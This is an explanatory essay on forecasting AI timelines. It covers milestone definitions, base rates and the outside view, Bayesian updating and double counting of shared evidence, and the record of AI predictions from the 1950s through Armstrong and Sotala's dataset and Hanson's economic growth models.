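# Base rates, observed trends and social influence in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

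## What timeline forecasts are and how evidence should change them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as taking over all the coding at a leading AI company or doing every task that human workers do. Academics, forecasting websites, AI companies and small research groups all publish timelines. They base them on theory, the record of past technologies and predictions, and measured trends in AI, and they read one another's forecasts. Their dates have changed a lot in a few years. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for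 the research organisation RAND. Whether that change was sensible depends on what people were forecasting and how much the events of those years should have changed a careful forecaster's estimate.

### A distribution, not a date

Forecasters usually quote a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The full forecast is a probability distribution over the years in which the milestone might arrive, with some probability left for never. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% point is five years before the median, and the 90% point is more than fifty years after it. Most timelines also stretch further toward late dates than early ones, because AI cannot arrive in the past and nothing limits how late it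 can arrive.

Anyone who hears only "2032" misses all of that. In the same post, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept the median from the group's model but widened the spread on both sides, to about a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050. Someone planning for next year or for decades ahead would care more about those probabilities than about the median.

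A forecast also depends on assumptions. In 2026, the AI Futures Project noticed that its members had not agreed on whether their forecasts should allow for governments slowing AI down. Since the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that August, its forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A ten-year delay caused by a law would therefore not show those forecasts to be wrong.

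### The milestones

Much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different things. Of the five milestones that recur, Katja Grace and colleagues use two in their surveys of AI researchers, and the AI Futures Project uses the other three.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
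| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people |
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI |
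| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task |

The AI Futures Project sets a more exact test for each of its three milestones. An AC, placed in a present-day company and running on 5% of its computing power, would get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without any AI. Specifying a present-day company keeps the human baseline fixed as real engineers rely increasingly on AI. A SAR must pass the AC test and also match, on 1% of the computing power, the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher. Research taste is skill in choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. A TED-AI could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all those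 jobs at once, but half the country's AI computing power must be enough for any tenth of them.

An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used the term HLMI, but for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar than Grace's requirement of every task. TED-AI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's HLMI but looser than Grace's in that it leaves out manual work and does not require the machine to be cheaper than human workers.

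The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), and much of that gap comes from how the surveyors worded the questions. The FAOL question is about whether machines could do the jobs, not whether employers have switched to them, so Sarma and colleagues' claim that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability is doubtful. They are still right to distinguish the two. An AI system can exist inside the company that built it well before customers use it, and customers can use it well before it affects productivity or employment. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, though software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer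 scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making, and he put together a team to write it. About a year later, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman writes in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he then asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

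He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the rest, realised that about 40% of them had never finished. The others had taken seven to ten years, as far as he could recall. He rated this team slightly below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years, by which time the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used it.

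The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from the details of their own project, using the number of chapters left and the speed of the first two. Fox's answer used the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases. The teams he remembered were the reference class, the past cases chosen as similar enough to learn from. Their 40% failure rate was the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in that class. Fox had already known these facts but had not connected them to his own forecast. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that this is typical, and that people tend to treat their current problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

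Kahneman calls the outside view's match with the actual eight years a fluke and does not treat it as proof. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. The base rate is a starting point, which forecasters then adjust for what they know about the case. Because Fox rated the team below average, its forecast should have been a little worse than a 40% chance of failure and seven to ten years to finish.

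A well-chosen reference class is hard to find for AI. Fox could recall several teams that had done the same job, but no one can recall an earlier machine that overtook people at everything. A forecaster has to pick a looser class, such as inventions that people had long predicted or technologies that changed the whole economy, and different classes give different base rates. This leads many forecasters back to the inside view. One example is the AI Futures Project's model, which has separate parts for computing power, coding and research taste. Kokotajlo dislikes the label "inside view", but holds that such a detailed model is appropriate only for someone who has first asked simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible at all and whether serious experts expect it. Lifland also corrected the model's result in a way Kahneman would recognise, moving the median on Lifland's settings from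 late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

### How far a result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some milestone will arrive by 2035. Then an AI system gets a high score on a hard test, and the forecaster judges this result three times likelier if the milestone is coming by 2035 than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for learning from evidence, is simplest in odds:

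odds after the result = odds before it × (probability of the result if the belief is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose advanced AI arrives by 2035 in ten of a hundred possible futures, and the high score appears in 60% of those ten and 20% of the other ninety. The score then appears in 6 + 18 = 24 futures, and AI arrives by 2035 in 6 of those 24, or 25%.

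The multiplier, here three, is called the likelihood ratio. An impressive result can still have a ratio close to one if it would have been just as likely in a world where the milestone is fifty years away. The same ratio of three raises a probability of 50% to 75% but a probability of 1% to just under 3%, so two people can agree on what a test result means and still give very different forecasts.

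Now suppose the score had been low. Four of the ten early futures would remain and 72 of the other ninety, so the belief should fall to 4 out of 76, about 5.3%. Before the test, then, the forecaster faced a 24% chance of moving up to 25% and a 76% chance of moving down to 5.3%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 10%, exactly the belief held at the start. This is no accident of the numbers. For any claim H and any possible evidence E,

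P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H once E is known. The left side is present belief and the right side is the average of future belief. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule that name and illustrated it with a priest's account, from 1631, of witch trials in which fear proved the prisoner guilty and so did calm. If seeing something would raise a belief, failing to see it has to lower the belief.

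Some researchers at AI companies expect automated coders (ACs) soon. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project counts this as weak evidence that they are right, because if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

A forecaster who expects the next update to raise or lower their probability on average should make that change now. Kokotajlo may have broken this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines and expected his next revision to shorten his median, but left the median unchanged. This was a mistake if he meant the average of all the revisions he might make, but not if he meant only that a shorter timeline was the most likely outcome, with a smaller chance of a bigger move the other way. In April 2026 he moved his median for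 the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, but the reasons he gave were new measurements of AI coding and the strength of a new model, so the change does not show which he had meant.

### Why a median can drift for years

The rule applies to averages and need not hold for medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. The median is then always about six and a half years away, so each year without AGI moves the median date back by a year. After a decade the forecaster will look foolish, though the reasoning has not changed and may have been right all along. The probability of arrival by a fixed date does follow the rule. For a date ten years away, it starts at 65% and falls to 61% after one year without AGI. At the start, the forecaster saw a 90% chance of this four-point drop and a 10% chance that AGI would arrive that year,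 raising the probability by 35 points to 100%, so the expected change was zero.

A forecaster's median can also keep moving earlier even when every update is correct. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a fast world, where arrival is equally likely at any time from 2030 to 2040, and 70% to a slow world, where it is equally likely at any time from 2040 to 2100. The median is 2057. Each year brings a result that looks fast with probability two thirds in the fast world and one third in the slow one. Three fast-looking results in a row move the median to 2044, then 2037, then 2036. At the outset, the chance of that run was only 11%, and even the first fast-looking result was less likely than not, though the run may seem predictable in hindsight.

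Still, people do update too slowly, and statistics can help detect it. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove that when someone follows Bayes' rule, the movement of their belief equals the reduction in their uncertainty, on average. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. Someone who goes from 50% to 100% in fifty steps of one point has a total movement of only 0.005, while their uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. The same pattern across many questions would be strong evidence that they update too slowly. One person's timeline for one milestone is weak evidence, because the equality holds only on average.

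### Independent impressions and double counting

Forecasters also learn from each other, which makes it easy to count the same judgment more than once. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone, while an all-things-considered belief also gives weight to what others believe. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, asked people to say which of the two they were reporting, suspecting that most stated timelines might trace back to about ten people. Clarke had not counted, but if the suspicion is right, wide agreement could be an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

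On Clarke's account, a person can form an independent impression from someone else's argument, provided they examine it and find it convincing. Deference means moving towards a forecast because of who holds it. One reader objected that people find it hard to tell which they are doing, since those who believe they are weighing technical reasons are often just trusting the expert who supplied them.

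The two should be kept apart because forecasts can be pooled correctly only if one knows what evidence lies behind each. Suppose four more forecasters started at 10%, saw the same test result as the forecaster in the earlier example, and also moved to 25%. Together the five know no more than any one of them, so the pooled belief should be 25%. If each had instead seen a different result, unrelated to the others but equally strong, the ratio of three would apply five times, multiplying the odds by 243. That would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 27 to 1, or 96%. The five stated forecasts are the same in both cases, so averaging them gives 25% even when the evidence is separate, and treating them as separate gives 96% even when they all rest on one test.

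The shared starting point must also be counted only once. Another reader of Clarke's post suggested multiplying one's own odds by the other person's. For two of these forecasters, each at 1 to 3 (25%), that gives 1 to 9, or 10%, which is lower than either's own estimate because the multiplication counts their shared initial doubt twice. If their evidence is separate, the correct calculation starts from 1 to 9 once and multiplies by three twice, which gives even odds.

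Real forecasts mix observed trends with deference to other people's views. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast depended partly on how quickly AI's boost to programmers' speed was growing. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested that the boost (the speed-up factor minus one) was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the growth was slower. Anyone who then averages Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's counts some of Lifland's judgment twice.

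Agreement between methods, like agreement between people, needs care because the methods may not be independent. Kokotajlo dated the AC in three ways, using the length of coding tasks AI can complete, programmers' speed and company revenue. He was struck that they gave nearly the same answer, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the group conceded that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views when setting them. Sarma and colleagues treat expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, whose common shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. Yet they also report that the markets often moved quickly after major AI releases. The surveyed researchers and the model builders were watching the same releases, so at least part of the common shift reflects the same evidence.

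## 1950 to 2014: early predictions of human-level AI and their record

Since the 1950s, scientists have predicted dates for human-level AI, and many of those dates have passed. These predictions are therefore the most obvious reference class for a new forecast. It is only partly true that, as a popular summary has it, experts have always said AI is twenty years away and have always been wrong. How much this record should affect a forecast made today depends on why the earlier predictions failed.

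### The predictions and the reasons for them

In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Predictions with specific dates soon followed.

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped write some of the first AI programs, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Many early researchers thought that working out how to play great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing except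 play chess, so both Simon's date and the researchers' assumption about intelligence were wrong.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and found that people often exaggerate the early hype. He doubted that Simon meant human-level AI at all, because Simon had added that people would keep their comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in some kinds of work even if machines are better at everything, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in those kinds. The addition therefore softens Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about what machines would be able to do, which no machine of 1980 came close to fulfilling.

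The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to giving a distribution. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. He reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms had existed for only the last million or so. He therefore thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to the baby, and then to a baby Newton, would mostly be a matter of money. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. In 1962 Good predicted all this for 1978, and in 1970 he changed the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Nobody had built even the first useful brain by then.

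Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He pointed to programs that already played games, learned to play them, and handled abstract mathematics and some ordinary language. Critics later called this kind of argument the first-step fallacy, because it assumes that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent one. Thirty years after Minsky's prediction, AI was still a collection of narrow techniques.

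A more famous prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists this as one of his failed predictions, but Minsky denied saying it as soon as the article appeared. The article was also careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald", and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust it.

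In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. He estimated the human brain's computing power and extended the trend in computer power until machines would match it. Computers kept getting faster much as he had expected, but they did not have humanlike abilities by 2010. His argument also required that people find the right programs soon after the hardware became fast enough.

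Few people in the 1950s could have spotted the mistakes in early AI predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. Its organisers had built computers and had a record of breaking hard problems into simple models. Computers were already doing long calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody yet knew that recognising a face or following a conversation would be far harder for them. In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI research kept going from early success to grand claims to unexpected difficulty. He was right, but he was a philosopher with no background in computing, so readers had no reason to prefer his view based on his credentials.

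Most computer scientists were also more cautious than the famous forecasters. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in 20 years or less, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The median prediction therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, which was still too early but much later than Good's or Minsky's.

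### Unmet promises and lost funding

Governments had paid for much of this work, and some stopped after comparing the results with the promises. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would be able to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI, after which the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The American defence research agency made cuts at about the same time.

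Historians disagree about how bad this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, for example, dates the start of a boom to 1975. Funding in that boom went to expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow task. By 1986, one of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers remembered the 1960s, and in 1984 a panel of senior figures warned that inflated expectations could cause another winter, which did follow.

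The experience also changed how people forecast. In 1977 John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth organisers, put AI between five and 500 years away and said it would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". Researchers who later searched for published forecasts that gave a date found only three from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated computing power, and two were Moravec's. Collections of old predictions therefore contain few from the years when the field was most cautious.

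### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic study of the record. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and found 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

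Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that, and if they gave a range, he took the midpoint. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's prediction. If someone gave a date only for AI somewhat weaker or stronger than human-level, he used that date unchanged. He had to use judgment when the wording was ambiguous. For example, a person who said "within thirty years" in 1970 might have meant a range, which would give 1985, or an end date, which would give 2000.

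The predicted dates varied widely. Excluding the seven beyond 2100, their standard deviation was 26 years, and predictions fifty years apart were common. Many predictions still put AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, including 21 of the 62 (34%) that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert and 13 of the 33 (39%) they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. This partly supports the joke that AI is always twenty years away, although about two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range.

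Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that expert judgment is good when a task repeats and the expert soon learns whether each answer was right, and AI forecasting meets neither condition. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, progress that comes reliably from work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, as an example of a problem that needs insight. In 2014, nobody had a good way to predict when it would be proved. If human-level AI needs several such insights, its date is at least as hard to predict.

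Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It labeled 62 entries "expert authority", meaning that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgment. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken the label to mean that the predictor was an expert. They therefore counted experts who gave reasons as non-experts, and outsiders who cited experts as experts. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

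Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the predictor's actual field. The tendency to predict human-level AI in about twenty years appeared mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. The share of predictions that put it 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

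One explanation for the cluster is that people want to be alive when AI arrives, perhaps because they hope it will cure ageing. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed that people predict exciting technologies will arrive at the latest date they can still expect to be alive. He called this the "Maes-Garreau law", after the researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. If it were true, a 30-year-old would typically predict AI in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten.

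Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis by Grace's research group, found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the number of years they expected AI to take. This is practically zero, but the hypothesis requires a strongly negative correlation. Wishful thinking may still have influenced some individuals, but it does not explain the pattern.

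### Who makes predictions

Before analysing the dataset, AI Impacts removed survey results, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that were not about general AI. It also added some predictions that the search had missed. This left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, about 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The groups were small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others.

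AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that these gaps could arise from who chooses to enter the field. People who think AI will come soon are more likely to make a career of it, and those who think AGI is close are more likely to work on AGI. Insiders would therefore give earlier dates than outsiders even if they learned nothing relevant on the job. AI Impacts estimates that this bias could be up to about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and the public.

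Insiders might also predict earlier dates because they know more. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers how the data would look if the cause were selection, expertise or the planning fallacy (the optimism that Kahneman's team showed about its own project), and finds that the graphs would be too similar to tell apart. There is separate evidence that willingness to speak up affects which predictions become public, since people with a surprising date are more likely to publish it. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was around a decade.

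The collection also draws heavily on a few social circles. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 predictions to three sources: five to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to futurists who had mostly met on the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 to one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded MIRI, which paid for the search. A search of machine-learning researchers' writings might have produced a different pattern, so the cluster is weak evidence about experts in general.

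### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Surveys can reach people who would never volunteer a date. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a 2012–2013 poll of four groups, two of which were made up of people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The poll asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. Müller and Bostrom used HLMI in a looser sense that covers most professions rather than every task.

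| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

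The overall median of 2040 is the same as the median for the AGI group, which had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The medians also exclude anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90% question.

Sceptics may have been less willing to take part. Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, pressed them for an answer and got three replies. Two gave earlier dates than their group typically did. The third gave human-level AI a 50% chance by a year 55 years later than the group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that those who hadn't replied expected AI later, but three replies could hardly have shown such a difference. They presented the poll as a measure of opinion, not a well-founded prediction.

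### Should past failures count against present forecasts?

By 2012, 15 of the dated predictions had come due and all 15 had failed. No other result was possible, because a dated prediction of the first human-level AI fails if the date passes without one, and none can succeed until the AI exists. Someone looking back from 2039 would see only failures whether AI was going to arrive in 2040 or five centuries later. The failures therefore do little to distinguish between those two cases, since the likelihood ratio between them is close to one.

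The failed predictions also all look too optimistic, partly because only dates that are too early can be proven wrong before AI arrives. Evidence of a bias towards early dates therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the differences AI Impacts found between groups of forecasters.

People who predicted when human-level AI would arrive disagreed by decades while looking at much the same facts, so most of them must have been far off, whatever the true date. A forecaster who learns that a source is unreliable should give it less weight and rely on other evidence, which may point to an early or a late date. Armstrong and Sotala likewise called for much more uncertainty in any timeline rather than for later dates.

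The record of failed predictions is also evidence about AI itself, though weaker evidence than people often suppose. Fifty years without human-level AI are about 117 times more likely if its yearly chance of arriving is 1% than if it is 10%, so someone who began with even odds between the two should now give the 10% figure less than a 1% chance. But the same fifty years are only about 1.3 times more likely if the yearly chance is 0.5% rather than 1%, so they barely help to distinguish those two. The failures rule out the idea that AI was easy, which is roughly what Simon and Minsky believed, but not most other views. This reasoning also assumes that the chance was the same every year. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the 1950s, had 73,728 bits of memory, and failing to build a mind on such machines reveals little about what is possible on much larger ones. The base-rate formulas that later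 forecasters built on this kind of reasoning have the same problem.

### Testing for a receding horizon

In AI Impacts' dataset, the correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it allowed for AI to arrive was 0.13, which is close to zero. This fits the saying that AI is always twenty years away, since forecasters closing in on a fixed date would have allowed one year less with each year that passed. Good's own predictions fit the same pattern, with central dates 20, 16 and 24 years ahead in 1959, 1962 and 1970.

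The test is weak, however, because most of the predictions were made by different people and within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period for much of a trend to appear. A flat line also does not prove bad reasoning, because a constant yearly chance of arrival would produce one too.

The forecasts of the 2020s are a stronger test of the habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, because they moved more than a fixed distance can explain. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2060 in 2022, 38 years away, to 2047 in 2023, 24 years away. A fixed distance would have moved the date one year later, to 2061. The Metaculus median for AGI went from about 50 years away to about seven, well short of the usual range. Sarma and colleagues ask in their April 2026 review whether the recent shortening is a response to real progress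 or the old habit again, and point out that 2047 is still about two decades away, as the habit would suggest.

The six earliest predictions in AI Impacts' dataset, all made before 1980, allowed less time than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. They came from a period when new programs were impressing the people who saw them. Similar excitement could have shortened timelines again in the 2020s, whether or not AGI was near. The accuracy of forecasts of nearer events should help show whether timelines shortened because of excitement or because AGI was closer. Simon's ten-year forecast for computer chess took forty years to come true, and by the late 1960s the missed deadline was already a reason to doubt his longer-range forecasts.

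## 2008 to 2021: using past technologies to estimate a base rate

Old predictions about AI are a poor guide to when it will arrive, so some forecasters turned to the history of technology. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether that history applies to AI, in blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and disagreed mostly about what would happen next. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky's figure was above 10%.

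Those numbers reflected a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to compare AI with earlier cases, such as Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build still better tools. The team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never became radically more productive and lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he expected the same to be true of AI.

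Yudkowsky thought the comparison was bewildering. He accepted the outside view for cases like Kahneman's textbook, where the past projects had similar causes and people are reliably too optimistic. But he thought self-improving AI would change the causes. Computer chips had improved at a steady rate for decades while the engineers who improved them thought at human speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, progress ought to be faster than the old trend. Yudkowsky thought this kind of reasoning supported only loose, qualitative conclusions, so he would not say how much faster, and the argument could not give a date.

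Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the period after machines have taken over research. Until then, people still do the work, and most of the causes of past trends remain. He himself said he would not bet against someone who extended the trend in chips from 2008 to 2015.

### Growth modes

Hanson's main reference class was the few occasions when growth sped up. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three periods of exponential growth to estimates of world output over the last two million years. He added an earlier period using the size of the largest animal brains.

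| Period | Time to double | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, but in his model industrial growth settles at a doubling time of 6.3 years after a long transition.

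Each period's growth was roughly 150 to 250 times faster than that of the period before. If the next speed-up were the same size, output would double every one to two weeks. Hanson estimated when it would come by assuming that the industrial period would last for as many doublings as an earlier one. The next transition should have come by 1996 if that earlier period was hunting or farming, and would come in 2072 if it was the period of brain growth. Other versions of the calculation gave dates as late as 2162.

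Hanson connected this series to AI separately, in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, while manufacturing, farming and energy each make up only a small part of the economy. He reasoned that only something that could replace human labour would speed up the whole economy at once. He guessed that this would be a computer copy of a human brain rather than a program people had written.

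To test the method, Hanson refitted his models using only the data up to 1900. A version with four growth periods predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century; it actually grew 37-fold. The three-period version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the full arrival of industrial growth forty years later than the same model fitted to the complete data. He concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

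The data are also thin. Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the evidence on the animal, hunting and early farming periods is poor. That leaves two speed-ups in human history, to farming and to industry. Brian Holtz, commenting on a similar model on the forum LessWrong, doubted that two events could show that a series exists. The forecaster Ege Erdil replied that expecting present growth to continue for ever is just as much of an assumption, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some model.

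The same history can also look like one continuous acceleration. According to the post *Hyperbolic growth*, successive doublings of economic output since the year 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. On this reading there was no sudden step to industry, so there is no interval between steps to measure. Hanson tested a curve of this kind and found an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own models. The curve also predicted infinite output in 2004. But Hanson's models had more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier.

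### What fraction of the way?

Hanson also asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. People are probably better at judging progress they have seen than at predicting future progress. He began in 2012 with his own estimate of 5–10% for the areas he knew best.

If a field covers 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, so 380 remain. At 10%, 180 remain. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers Hanson had collected by 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said constraint satisfaction, his subfield, had passed human level twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on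 fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports that the median of these answers implied a wait of 372 years from 2020.

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in a larger survey and got a very different result. The 107 usable answers implied a median wait of only 36 years from 2020, though this depended heavily on how long respondents had worked in their subfield.

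| Time in subfield | Answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years' experience, which explains part of the gap. His sample was also very small, and AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that people may have shifted their answers towards his own view because he asked them in conversation.

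The pattern in the table could arise because newcomers were easily impressed or because progress had recently sped up. In the second case, newcomers would have seen only the fast years, while veterans would have averaged them with the slow ones. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating.

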